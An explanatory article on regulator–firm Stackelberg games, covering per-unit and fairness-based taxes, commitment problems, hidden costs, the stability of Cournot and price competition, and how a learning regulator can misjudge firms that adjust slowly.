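# Two-level games between a regulator and profit-maximising firms: the best-response assumption and the stability of learned regulation

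## What is the game between a regulator and profit-maximising firms?

A two-level game between a regulator and firms is a model in which the regulator first sets a rule, such as a tax, a subsidy or a price cap, and the firms then choose the prices or quantities that earn them the most under it. Economists have used such models to study carbon taxes, utility prices, mining taxes and the fees that online marketplaces charge sellers. More recently, computer scientists have used a learning algorithm as the regulator. The algorithm tries different policies in a simulated market, measures how prices and sales respond, and keeps the policies that work. In both approaches, the regulator has to predict what firms will do. The usual prediction, called the best-response assumption, is that firms know the rule, maximise their current profit under it, and finish adjusting before it changes.

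### The players and the order of moves

Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, give the standard sequence for a market with one firm. The regulator commits to a tax schedule. The firm's production cost is then drawn at random, and the firm learns it but the regulator does not. The firm posts a price knowing both its cost and the schedule. Consumers then decide whether to buy, and all payments are made.

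Consumers buy when the product is worth more to them than its price. The firm wants to maximise profit. The regulator usually wants to maximise consumer surplus (the gap between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay) plus λ times the firm's profit, where λ is between 0 and 1. This sum is the total gain from trade when λ = 1 and consumer surplus alone when λ = 0.

Take a monopolist that faces the demand q = 10 − p, where p is the price buyers pay and q the number of units they buy. Each unit costs 2 to make, and the firm owes a tax of t on each unit it sells. Its profit is

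(p − 2 − t)(10 − p).

A small rise in the price brings in a little more on each of the 10 − p units it still sells, and costs the firm its margin, p − 2 − t, on the sales it loses. The two effects balance when 10 − p = p − 2 − t, so the best price is

p = (12 + t)/2.

With no tax, the firm charges 6, sells 4 units and makes a profit of 16. With a tax of 2, it charges 7, sells 3 and makes a profit of 9.

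The regulator's best tax depends on λ. Suppose that consumers receive the tax revenue and pay for any subsidy. Substituting the firm's price into the regulator's objective and maximising over t gives these answers:

| Weight on profit, λ | Best tax per unit | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 7.33 | 2.67 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | −8 (a subsidy) | 2 | 8 | 64 |

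A regulator that cares only about consumers taxes the firm, because the tax revenue more than makes up for the higher price. One that cares only about the total gain from trade pays a large subsidy to bring the price down to cost, and the whole 64 ends up as profit. Wei and Zou study regulators that cannot pay subsidies, which European Union rules on state aid often prevent. With a flat tax and λ above one half, such a regulator does best here by leaving the firm alone.

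A flat tax, though, does not target particular prices. A prohibitive tax on any price above 2 would act as a price cap and bring the price down to cost without a subsidy, but the regulator would need to know that the cost is 2.

### The two-level problem

The calculation above had two layers: first the firm's problem for any given tax, then the regulator's problem with the firm's answer substituted in. The general version has the same form. Let τ stand for the policy, whatever it consists of. When several firms compete, the best price for each depends on what its rivals charge, so their joint response is a Nash equilibrium: a set of prices from which no single firm gains by deviating, with the policy held fixed. Write that set as p∗(τ). The regulator then chooses τ to maximise

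W(τ, p∗(τ)),

where W is its measure of welfare. The policy enters twice, once directly and once through the prices it brings about. The best τ, together with the firms' response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

A regulator that leaves out the inner layer can badly misjudge what a tax will raise. Suppose it wants revenue and sees the untaxed monopolist selling 4 units. It would expect a tax of 4 per unit to raise 16. But the firm increases its price to 8 and sells only 2 units, so the tax raises 8, which is the most any flat tax can raise in this market.

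Sinha, Malo and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-objective Stackelberg Game Between a Regulating Authority and a Mining Company*, apply the method to a proposed gold mine at Kuusamo, a tourist region in northern Finland where opponents feared for the river and the ski slopes. In their model, the government wants tax revenue and little pollution, and the mine wants profit. In the simple form of the model, the mine's best output under a tax of τ per unit is (99 − τ)/4. If the government cares only about revenue, substituting this output into its problem gives a tax of 49.5. If it gives equal weight to revenue and pollution, the tax rises by half the damage per unit. They add that the government must have information about the mine's costs.

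The formulation also assumes that p∗(τ) is unique, which is not always true. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, describe a firm whose fixed cost uses up everything it can earn under a price cap. It makes zero profit whether it produces or shuts down, so both are best responses, but buyers lose heavily if it shuts down. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, describes the two usual ways to handle such ties. The optimistic version assumes that the follower breaks them in the leader's favour, and the pessimistic version assumes that it breaks them against the leader. With several firms, one policy may also lead to more than one Nash equilibrium. Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, cite a 2020 result that finding the best policy against the least favourable equilibrium is NP-hard even with two followers, which in practice means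 that the computation can grow very quickly with the size of the game.

Salas also points out that a two-level problem can be read as the leader's problem with a model of the follower inside it, rather than as a game. This reading suits regulation well, because the function p∗(τ) is the regulator's model of the firms and can be wrong.

### Stackelberg's leader and the need for commitment

The idea of a leader and a follower dates from Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934), which took Augustin Cournot's nearly century-old model of two rival producers and let one anticipate the other's reaction. If two firms supply the same good with the demand and cost used above, the price is 10 minus their combined output. When neither firm can anticipate the other's reaction, each makes 8/3 units and earns a profit of about 7.1. When one leads, it makes 4 units and earns 8, while the follower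 does best by making 2 units and earns 4.

The leader keeps this gain only if it cannot change its output after the follower chooses. Once the follower has settled on 2 units, the leader would earn 9 by making 3 units, compared with 8 by making 4. A follower that expected this switch would not settle on 2, and the two firms would end up back at 8/3 units each.

Regulators face the same difficulty when they can change a policy after others have acted on it. Suppose a revenue-seeking regulator announces a tax of 4 and the monopolist sets a price of 8. If the regulator can still raise the tax, it will raise it to 6, the firm's whole margin per unit before tax, and a firm that expects this has no reason to produce. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the general argument, with a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there,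 but once the houses stand, its best course is to build dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, even if the government announces that there will be no dams, because they expect it to do better by breaking its word. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) attributes the loss to the government choosing its policy after private decisions have been made. It then ignores how the policy people expected affected those decisions, because it can no longer influence them.

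Real regulators have only partial commitment power. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, notes that under some readings of American legal doctrine a regulatory commission cannot bind its successors, and that British regulators of privatised utilities reset their price caps about every five years. Models that give the regulator full commitment power, such as Wei and Zou's, describe a stronger regulator than most countries have.

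### Baron and Myerson's hidden costs

To set the price cap of 2 in the monopolist example, the regulator had to know the firm's cost. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that knows only how likely each possible cost is. The regulator asks the firm to report its cost and uses the report to set both the price and a subsidy.

A low-cost firm gains by claiming to have high costs, because the regulator has to let a high-cost firm cover its costs. The best policy pays low-cost firms enough to make them report their costs truthfully, and limits that payment by offering high-cost firms worse terms. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) summarises the outcome for a regulator that favours consumers. The price never falls as the firm's cost rises, every firm except one with the lowest possible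 cost charges more than its cost, and the regulator lets a firm produce only if consumers gain at least the fixed cost of production.

For a firm with unit cost c, the price rule is

price = c + (1 − λ) F(c)/f(c),

where F(c) is the probability that the cost lies below c and f(c) is the probability density at c. If the regulator thinks any cost between 0 and 4 equally likely, F(c)/f(c) is simply c. A regulator that cares only about consumers then has the firm with cost 2 charge 4. That is twice what the price would be if the regulator knew the cost, and still well below the 6 that an unregulated monopolist charges.

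Later authors changed what the regulator knows and can do. Amador and Bagwell rule out both taxes and subsidies, and find conditions under which a simple price cap is best. Wei and Zou allow taxes again, and derive a schedule with no tax below a benchmark price and a rising tax above it. Guo and Shmaya assume that the regulator knows neither costs nor demand, and look for the policy whose worst case is least bad. The firm hardly changes across these papers, since it always observes the policy and chooses whatever earns it the most.

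### The best-response assumption and how it can fail

Research on learned regulation has adopted this model of the profit-maximising firm. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated planner trained to tax firms whose prices shut out one group of buyers. It assumes that firms are "equally adaptive" and always work out a best response to whatever policy is in force. This assumption combines three separate conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

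Firms may not know the rule. Suppose the regulator raises the tax from 0 to 2 and expects the monopolist to raise its price from 6 to 7. A firm that has missed the change keeps its price at 6, sells 4 units and earns 8, instead of the 9 it would earn at a price of 7. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. The follower already expects a particular move, so it attributes any surprise to noise and doesn't change its response. The leader's actual move then has no influence, so the leader may as well play as if both moved at once. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if the players never randomise. If they can randomise, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to Stackelberg's when the noise is small.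 A laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

The cost to firms of observing the regulator's move may be the more serious problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's move leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the move could not be observed. Looking up a single tax rate in a statute costs a firm almost nothing, but tracking a schedule that an algorithm recomputes every period probably costs more.

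A firm may also know the tax but fail to maximise current profit. If it adds the whole tax of 2 to its old price and stays at the new price of 8, it sells 2 units and earns 8 instead of 9. Other firms deliberately give up current profit to get a milder policy later.

Finally, a firm may adjust to its profit-maximising price too slowly. Suppose the monopolist closes half the remaining gap each period, so that after the tax rises to 2 its price goes from 6 to 6.5, then 6.75, and so on towards 7. A regulator that measures the price after one period will conclude that it rises by a quarter of the tax, when it eventually rises by half. If the regulator wants a price of 7.5, to discourage a polluting product for instance, it will set a tax of 6 when 3 would have been enough, and the price will end up at 9. Gerstgrasser and colleagues test the leader's policy against followers that use a specified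 learning procedure, which need not reach an equilibrium, so they don't have to assume that firms have finished adjusting. The regulator then has to know, or guess, how its firms learn.

The regulator cannot tell from one observation which failure it faces. A price of 6.5 under a tax of 2 is equally consistent with a firm halfway through its adjustment, a firm that believes the tax is 1, and a firm keeping its price down to influence the next tax. A longer record helps if the regulator holds the tax constant, because the slow firm's price keeps rising gradually while the misinformed firm's price does not change until the firm learns the true rate.

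### Policies set once, tied to data, or revised every period

The best-response assumption is harder for firms to satisfy when the policy changes more often. Thibodeau and colleagues train three versions of their planner. The simplest chooses one schedule to suit the average firm and keeps it for the whole run, so firms have to adjust only once. Another sets the schedule after observing each firm's profit and fairness score. Firms then have to understand a formula as well as a rate, and they have some influence over the formula's result because it depends on their own record. The third sets new rates at every step, and Thibodeau and colleagues state their assumption about adaptive firms for this version. Their firms do not compete with one another, so each firm's best response is a monopolist's best price, and there is no Nash equilibrium among rivals to reach. If the firms competed, the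 assumption would require all of them to reach a new equilibrium between one step and the next.

Constantly revising policy can make outcomes worse even when firms are fully rational. Kydland and Prescott considered a policymaker that estimates how the economy behaves, sets the best policy for that estimate, finds that behaviour has changed in response, and estimates again. In some plausible cases the process never converged, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. In most of their examples it did converge, but to a worse policy than the policymaker would have chosen if it had considered how its own rule affects private decisions.

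## How does a tax change the prices that firms choose, and do competing firms settle?

The monopolist in the earlier example raised its price from 6 to 7 when the regulator taxed each unit it sold. A tax on its profit at a fixed rate would have left the price at 6. A profit tax changes prices only if its rate depends on what the firm does, and a small change in such a tax can move the price a long way. When there are several firms, each one responds to its rivals' new prices or quantities as well as to the tax, and these responses do not always settle.

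### Why a flat profit tax leaves the price alone

Suppose the regulator takes a share τ of the firm's profit. At a price p the firm keeps

(1 − τ) π(p),

where π(p) is its profit before tax. Multiplying every option by the same positive number does not change which option is largest. The monopolist earns 16 at a price of 6 and 15 at a price of 7. After a 25% tax it keeps 12 or 11.25, so it still charges 6. Competing firms behave the same way. A flat profit tax does not alter any firm's best response to its rivals, so it does not alter the Nash equilibrium either, even if different firms pay different flat rates.

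The result depends on taxing true profit. If the regulator takes 25% of revenue and lets the firm deduct nothing, the firm keeps 0.75p on each unit and still spends 2 to make it. It then chooses the same price as it would with no tax and a unit cost of 2.67, so its best price rises to 6.33.

Thibodeau and colleagues simulate a planner that taxes unfair pricing at a rate that depends on a fairness score. Each firm sells to two groups of customers at a single price. Fairness is 1 minus the gap between the two groups' purchase rates, so if 90% of one group and 40% of the other buy, fairness is 0.5. The firm now keeps (1 − τ(f)) π(p), where f is its fairness at price p. Moving to a fairer price raises its after-tax profit when the share it keeps grows by a larger factor than its pre-tax profit shrinks.

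One simple schedule, τ = 1 − f, leaves the firm with f times its profit. Thibodeau and colleagues measure social welfare as profit times fairness, so under this schedule the price that maximises the firm's after-tax profit also maximises the regulator's measure. Their learned schedules instead set one rate for each of five fairness brackets, and these steps lead firms to behave quite differently.

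### A firm with two good prices

Firm A in their simulation shows what the steps do. The probability that a customer buys at price p is

1 / (1 + e^−(b + wp)),

with b = 6.4757 and w = −1.926 for group 1, and b = 15.79 and w = −2.369 for group 2. Half of group 1 buys at a price of 3.36, and half of group 2 at 6.67. Suppose that the groups are the same size. The product costs nothing to make, so profit equals revenue.

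The firm can charge a high price and sell almost entirely to group 2, or charge a low price and sell to both groups. Revenue per potential customer has a peak for each strategy. At a price of 5.54, 93% of group 2 and 1.5% of group 1 buy, so revenue is 2.63 and fairness is 0.08. At 3.25, practically all of group 2 and 55% of group 1 buy, so revenue is 2.52 and fairness is 0.55. Between the peaks, revenue drops to 2.44 at a price of about 4.2. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, credit Joan Robinson with observing in 1933 that a monopoly selling to groups with different sensitivity to price can have several local profit peaks and must pick the highest.

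Without a tax, firm A charges 5.54. Now let the regulator tax only the lowest bracket, fairness below 0.20. The firm keeps 2.631(1 − τ) at the high price and the full 2.524 at the low one. The two are equal when

τ = 1 − 2.524/2.631 ≈ 4.05%.

At a rate of 4%, the firm still charges 5.54 and pays about 0.105 per potential customer in tax. At 4.1%, it cuts its price by 41%, to 3.25. Fairness rises from 0.08 to 0.55 and pre-tax profit times fairness from 0.21 to 1.40, but the tax raises nothing because the firm has left the taxed bracket. A regulator that tried rates of 1%, 2% and 3% would see no change in the price and could easily conclude that the tax does not work.

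The critical rate is also sensitive to small changes in demand. In their noisy experiments, Thibodeau and colleagues periodically redraw the demand parameters with a standard deviation of 0.1. If w for group 1 shifts by that amount to −1.826, the two peaks become almost exactly level and the firm needs practically no tax to choose the fairer price. If it shifts the other way, to −2.026, the low-price peak yields only 2.40. The firm then does better to leave the bottom bracket by *raising* its price to 6.07, which drives away enough of group 2 to bring fairness up to 0.20 and still yields revenue of 2.45. Any rate above about 6.4% on the lowest bracket triggers this response, so a tax meant to bring group 1 into the market would shut out part of group 2 instead.

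All these jumps assume that the firm compares every possible price. Under a 5% tax on the lowest bracket, a firm that charges 5.54 keeps 2.50. It would earn more at 3.25, but if it tried only small price changes it would stay at 5.54, because every price between 3.6 and 5.5 earns it less.

### Stopping at the threshold

To get firm A into the top bracket (fairness of 0.80 or more), the regulator has to tax the other brackets too. The table gives the firm's highest pre-tax profit in each bracket, and the tax rate on that bracket above which the firm would prefer to be in the top bracket, untaxed. Each bracket includes its lower bound.

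| Fairness bracket | Best price | Fairness | Revenue | Rate above which the top bracket is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 5.54 | 0.08 | 2.63 | 9.6% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | just above 3.57 | just under 0.40 | 2.50 | 4.9% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 2.52 | 5.8% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 3.15 | 0.60 | 2.52 | 5.7% |
| 0.80 to 1 | 2.64 | 0.80 | 2.38 | n/a |

Inside the top bracket, a higher price still brings in more revenue, so the firm stops at the edge of the bracket, with a price of 2.64 and fairness of exactly 0.80. Fairness also reaches 0.80 at a price of 7.25, but only because hardly anyone in either group buys, and revenue is 0.73. Firms with different customers would often stop at 0.80 too. Economists call it bunching when many firms sit exactly at a threshold and few sit just short of it.

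Raising fairness from 0.55 to 0.60 costs the firm only 0.14% of its revenue, so a tax rate of 0.2% on the middle bracket is enough to make the firm do it. The next step, from 0.60 to 0.80, costs 5.7%.

Under the smooth schedule τ = 1 − f, firm A would charge about 2.45, reach fairness of 0.85 and pay 15% of its profit in tax. Under a five-step version of that schedule, with rates of 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and zero, it would reach fairness of 0.80 and pay no tax. Steps are easier to explain and enforce, but they give the firm no reason to improve its fairness within a bracket.

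In the simulation, the share of each group that buys fluctuates randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a firm aiming for exactly 0.80, the edge of the bracket, would often fall into the bracket below. A cautious firm would aim higher. Aiming for 0.85 would cost firm A about 4% of the revenue it earns at 0.80.

### Competing firms that choose quantities

Firm A has no rivals, so it stops adjusting once it finds its best price. For competing firms, suppose, as before, that the price is 10 minus total output and each unit costs 2 to make. With n firms and a tax of t per unit, each firm makes (8 − t)/(n + 1) units in the Nash equilibrium. The tax raises the equilibrium price by nt/(n + 1), which is half the tax for a monopolist, two-thirds for two firms and three-quarters for three.

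Whether firms reach that equilibrium is a separate matter. The oldest model of how they might do so, which goes back to Cournot, has each firm assume that its rivals will repeat last period's output. A firm whose rivals made R units in total then makes

(8 − t − R)/2.

Suppose the firms are in equilibrium without a tax, the regulator introduces a tax of 2, and all firms respond at the same time. Output per firm then changes as follows.

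| Period | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 2.67 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.98 | 1 | 0 |
| New equilibrium | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Two firms converge to the new equilibrium. Three firms each alternate between 1 and 2 units forever, so the price alternates between 7 and 4. The price was 4 before the tax, and the new equilibrium price is 5.5. A regulator that checked the price once would conclude either that it had risen by 3 or that it hadn't risen at all. With four firms, the swings in output grow until output reaches zero.

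The number of firms matters because all firms correct for the same error at once. If each firm makes d units more than in equilibrium, its rivals together make (n − 1)d units too many. Each firm responds by producing (n − 1)d/2 units less than in equilibrium, which is half its rivals' excess. The error therefore changes sign every period, and its size is multiplied by (n − 1)/2, which is 0.5 for two firms, 1 for three and 1.5 for four. Any differences between the firms' starting outputs halve each period.

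Economists usually attribute this result to Theocharis, who published it in 1960. Cánovas and colleagues point out that the Swedish economist Tord Palander had stated it under more general conditions in 1939. Palander's condition for stability is that (n − 1) times the slope of the firms' response to their rivals' output is less than 1 in absolute value.

Neither Palander nor Theocharis accounted for the fact that output cannot be negative. With this limit, the swings cannot grow forever, and the four firms in the table end up alternating between 0 and 3 units each. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more firms and equal costs, almost every starting point leads to this pattern, in which every firm shuts down in one period and produces a monopolist's output in the next.

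Other outcomes are possible when firms have unequal costs. In one of their examples, the highest price anyone will pay is 1, three firms have a unit cost of 0.8 and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. If all four start from zero output, the low-cost firm ends up as a steady monopolist. If the other three have a unit cost of 0.5 instead, the market alternates for ever between two states. In one period the low-cost firm makes 0.1 units and the others make nothing, and in the next the low-cost firm makes 0.4 and each of the others makes 0.2.

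Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, show that when demand is linear, firms that all respond at once always reach either a Nash equilibrium or a two-period cycle. Their argument relies on the fact that best responses reverse direction. If every firm produces more in one period, every firm's next response is lower, and the response after that is higher again. Outputs must therefore fall into a repeating pattern, which Liu and colleagues then show cannot be longer than two periods.

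These cycles require firms to learn very slowly. In the four-firm cycle, each firm expects its rivals to produce nothing when they are about to produce 3 units each. The total output of 12 would make the price in the formula negative, and two periods later the firms repeat the mistake. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, object that the model "attributes extreme foolishness to the players", because their forecasts can be wrong in a regular pattern that they never notice.

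Small changes in behaviour also remove the cycle. Liu and colleagues note that firms that respond one at a time always reach the equilibrium. If the three firms in the table take turns after the tax, the first cuts its output to 1, the second to 1.5 and the third to 1.75. The first then raises its output to 1.375, and all three continue towards 1.5.

Slower adjustment also helps firms settle. If every firm closes only a fraction k of the gap between its current output and its best response, the formula above becomes a multiplier of 1 − k(n + 1)/2, and the process settles whenever k is below 4/(n + 1). Four firms that each move halfway go from 1.6 to 1.1, then 1.225, and quickly approach 1.2. Slow adjustment led to a badly set tax in the earlier example, where the regulator measured the price too soon, but in this market the firms would not settle without it.

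Firms may also differ in how they decide. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) mixes firms that respond to last period's output with firms that play the Nash equilibrium or forecast correctly, and obtains the three-firm threshold as a special case. If two of four firms hold their output at the equilibrium level, only the other two have to adjust, and two firms always converge. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions. The threshold of three is therefore specific to firms that all adjust fully, at the same moment and by the same backward-looking rule.

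### Competing firms that choose prices

Firms that set prices usually settle more easily. Suppose that two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each sells 8 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's. Each unit again costs 2, and the regulator charges a tax of t per unit. The best price is then

p = (12 + 2t + r)/4.

Without a tax, both firms charge 4. After a tax of 3, both first respond by raising their prices to 5.5, then to 5.88 and then to 5.97. Their prices approach the new equilibrium of 6 without exceeding it.

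A firm that chooses its output cuts back when its rivals expand, so firms overshoot when they all adjust at once. But firms that choose prices usually raise them when their rivals do, which makes their prices what economists call strategic complements. With linear demand, the error then shrinks by at least half each period, however many firms there are, as long as a general price rise does not increase any firm's sales.

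Milgrom and Roberts prove more generally that the price game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, which firms reach from any starting point, when demand is linear or takes one of two other common forms, logit and constant elasticity of substitution. Firms reach it even if they don't follow Cournot's rule, as long as each firm's choices eventually become ones it could justify by some forecast based on its rivals' recent behaviour. Firms meet this condition if they respond to their rivals' average past behaviour or update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

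They also show that a rise in one firm's costs raises every firm's price. If the regulator in the example taxes only one of the two firms by 3 per unit, that firm's price rises to 5.6 and its rival's to 4.4. The regulator therefore cannot use the rival as an unaffected comparison group when it measures the tax's effect.

*Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) surveys this theory and its limits. When a game of this type has several equilibria, repeated best responses lead into the range between the lowest and the highest, but may not settle on one of them. Not every price game is of this type. The survey cites research on Belgian manufacturing which found that large firms respond strongly to competitors' prices and small firms not at all. A tax on a large firm may therefore spread through a market of large firms in several rounds of price changes, while small firms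 adjust only to their own tax.

The same theory helps explain why two quantity-setting firms settle when larger groups may not. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a two-firm quantity game with linear demand becomes a game of strategic complements if one firm's output is measured on a reversed scale, where a higher value means less output. This doesn't work with three firms, because at least two of their scales must run in the same direction.

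### Edgeworth price cycles

The products in the examples so far differ at least a little. When products are identical, the cheapest seller takes the whole market, and prices may never settle even though firms look ahead. In the 1920s, the economist Francis Edgeworth argued that price competition between firms with limited capacity generally has no steady equilibrium. He described a cycle in which firms undercut one another until the price war becomes too costly, one of them raises its price, the others follow, and the undercutting begins again.

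*A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988) shows that such cycles can occur without limits on capacity. Two firms take turns setting a price, which then stands for two periods. Production costs nothing, total sales at price p are 1 − p, and firms can charge only multiples of one sixth. Each firm cares about future as well as current profits. In one equilibrium, a firm facing a price of 5/6 charges 4/6, its rival replies with 3/6, and so on down to zero. Each firm then waits for the other to raise its price, because the first to do so can then be undercut, until eventually one of them returns to 5/6. If firms value future profits almost as much as current ones, the firm whose turn it is stays at zero with a probability of about 0.3 and otherwise raises its price.

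Each firm undercuts its rival because it correctly expects that the rival would otherwise undercut it, so these firms are not making Cournot's forecasting mistake. A myopic firm in the same market would have no reason to restart the cycle, because raising its price above its rival's would bring it no sales that period.

Maskin and Tirole also find an equilibrium with a steady price in the same market. Both firms charge the monopoly price of 1/2, and neither cuts it because a cut would start a price war. A regulator that knew costs and demand perfectly would still not know which pattern to expect. In the steady equilibrium, a fall in costs, for example from a subsidy, might not change the price, because firms would fear that any cut would start a war. Maskin and Tirole caution that this conclusion depends on which equilibrium the firms play after costs change.

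Price cycles of this kind also seem to occur in many retail petrol markets, which led Noel (2004) to study them in *Edgeworth Cycles and Focal Prices*. His computations produce cycles in a range of more realistic models, including ones with three firms, different products or limited capacity. In a market with such cycles, a regulator would have to compare average prices over whole cycles before and after a tax, because comparing single days would reveal little about its effect.

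### Tax thresholds that leave firms without an equilibrium

A stepped tax can keep firms changing their prices forever, even in a market where they would otherwise settle quickly. In the earlier example, two price-setting firms each sell 8 − 2p + r units at a cost of 2 per unit. Without a tax, each charges 4, sells 4 units and earns a profit of 8. The regulator wants them to serve more people, so it imposes a 28% profit tax on any firm that sells fewer than 6 units.

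If both firms charge 4, each keeps 5.76 after tax. One firm then cuts its price to 3, because it would sell 6 units, avoid the tax and keep 6. Its rival now has fewer customers and would have to charge 2.50 to sell 6 units, which would earn it 3. The rival instead charges 3.75 and pays the tax, which leaves it 4.41. This lower price takes customers back from the first firm, which would now have to charge 2.88 to sell 6 units and would earn 5.25. It can keep 5.41 by charging 3.94 and paying the tax, so it raises its price. The rival can now gain by avoiding the tax, so it cuts its price to 2.97, and the sequence continues with the roles reversed.

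No pair of prices brings this to an end. The market has no pure-strategy equilibrium, which means no Nash equilibrium in which each firm simply picks a price. Whether one exists depends on the tax rate:

- Below 25%, both firms pay the tax and charge 4.
- Between 25% and about 31%, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.
- Between about 31% and 56%, one firm charges 2.86 and escapes the tax, while the other charges 3.71 and pays it.
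- Above about 56%, the equilibrium disappears again, because the firm that was paying now wants the exemption too.

Competing firms can fail to settle because each firm's best price drops suddenly when its rival's price passes a threshold. With a 28% tax, a firm whose rival charges just under 3.85 does best to pay the tax and charge about 3.96. If the rival charges slightly more, the firm gains enough customers to make the exemption worth having, and its best price drops to 2.92. An equilibrium is a point where the two firms' best-response curves cross, and the gap that this drop leaves in each curve can keep them from crossing.

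Amir and De Castro (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*, show that a game with two players who each choose one number has a pure-strategy equilibrium if one player's response curve rises without jumps and the other's jumps only upwards, if at all. A tax on any price above a fixed limit causes an upward jump, which this result permits in one player's response. As the rival's price rises, the firm holds its own price at the limit for a while, then jumps to a higher price once that price is worth the tax. If both firms' responses only rise, the older theory of strategic complements guarantees an equilibrium, even if both responses jump. Amir and De Castro's result does not extend to three or more players without further assumptions.

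Such gaps can also arise without stepped taxes. According to Cánovas and colleagues, Palander studied two firms selling to groups that differ in their sensitivity to price, and found that the firms' response curves break into separate pieces that may cross several times or not at all. Firm A's two peaks would create the same difficulty if it had a competitor.

An equilibrium can also be mixed, meaning that firms choose at random among several prices. If firms can charge only whole cents up to some maximum, there is always at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. When it is mixed, the regulator's prediction p∗(τ) is a set of probabilities rather than a set of prices, and the regulator has to judge its policy by averages.

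*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) simulates two insurers, and separately five lenders, competing under a learned tax with 20 fairness brackets. Each firm sets a separate price for each income group, and customers choose among firms according to logit demand. Without the tax, each group is a separate market of the kind Milgrom and Roberts analysed, with one stable equilibrium. The tax links these markets because a firm's bracket depends on the difference between its shares of each group, and those shares depend on its rivals' prices. A rival's price change can therefore move a firm into a different bracket even if the firm keeps its own prices the same.

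Thibodeau and colleagues report that prices converged to a Nash equilibrium in their benchmark runs, including one with a simple 20-step tax. This is encouraging for the two markets they simulate, but a different set of rates could still fall into a gap like the one between 25% and 31%. Their firms look for the best prices with Powell's method, a numerical search that does not need profit to change smoothly but can stop at a local peak, so prices that have stopped moving are not necessarily best responses. For example, a search that started near 5.54 could leave firm A there even when the tax made 3.25 the better price.

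## How can a regulator learn a policy without knowing firms' costs or demand?

In the examples so far, the regulator knew the firms' costs and demand, so it could work out how they would respond. Most regulators see prices and sales but not the costs and demand curves behind them. They can still try a policy, see how it performs and adjust it, as a learning algorithm does. But firms adjust at the same time, so the same policy scores differently from one period to the next.

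Suppose the monopolist that sells 10 − p units at a cost of 2 each moves its price halfway towards the most profitable one every period, and the regulator's score is consumer surplus plus tax revenue. With a tax of 2 per unit, the regulator scores 16 while the price is still 6, 13.1 when it reaches 6.5, and 10.5 once it settles at 7. With a tax of 4, it scores 24 at first and 10 in the end. A regulator that judges each tax by its first period will therefore choose 4, even though 2 gives a higher score once the price has settled.

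### Direct and response effects

Let p∗(τ) be the price at which the firm settles under policy τ, and W(τ, p) the regulator's score. By the chain rule, the total effect of a small change in policy is

dW/dτ = ∂W/∂τ + (∂W/∂p)(dp∗/dτ).

The term ∂W/∂τ is the direct effect, which is how much W would change with the policy if the price stayed fixed. The rest is the response effect, which is how much the price changes with the policy multiplied by how much W changes with the price.

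In the example, W = (10 − p)²/2 + t(10 − p). Starting from no tax, a tax of 1 per unit would raise 4 in revenue if the price stayed at 6. A price rise of 1 costs consumers about 4, and the firm passes on half the tax, so the total effect on W is 4 − 4 × ½ = 2 per unit of tax. The two effects cancel at a tax of 2.67, the best tax found earlier for this regulator.

A regulator that followed only the direct effect would keep raising the tax past that point until it reached 8, when the price would be 10 and sales zero. The direct effect equals the number of units sold, so it stays positive as long as anyone buys.

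The implicit function theorem gives the missing piece, dp∗/dτ. At its best price, the firm's marginal profit ∂π/∂p is zero. When the tax changes, the price has to move by just enough to keep it at zero, which requires

dp∗/dt = −(∂²π/∂p∂t) / (∂²π/∂p²).

The monopolist's marginal profit is 12 + t − 2p, so the formula gives −1/(−2) = ½.

With several firms, each has its own condition, and all of them must hold at once. If F(p, τ) = 0 stands for the whole list of conditions, the response is

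dp∗/dτ = −(∂F/∂p)⁻¹ (∂F/∂τ),

where ∂F/∂p is a matrix showing how each firm's marginal profit depends on every firm's price. For the two price-setting firms in the earlier example, the marginal profit is 12 + 2t + r − 4p. If the rival's price r stayed fixed, a tax of 1 would raise a firm's price by ½. Solving both conditions together gives ⅔, because each firm also reacts to the other's increase.

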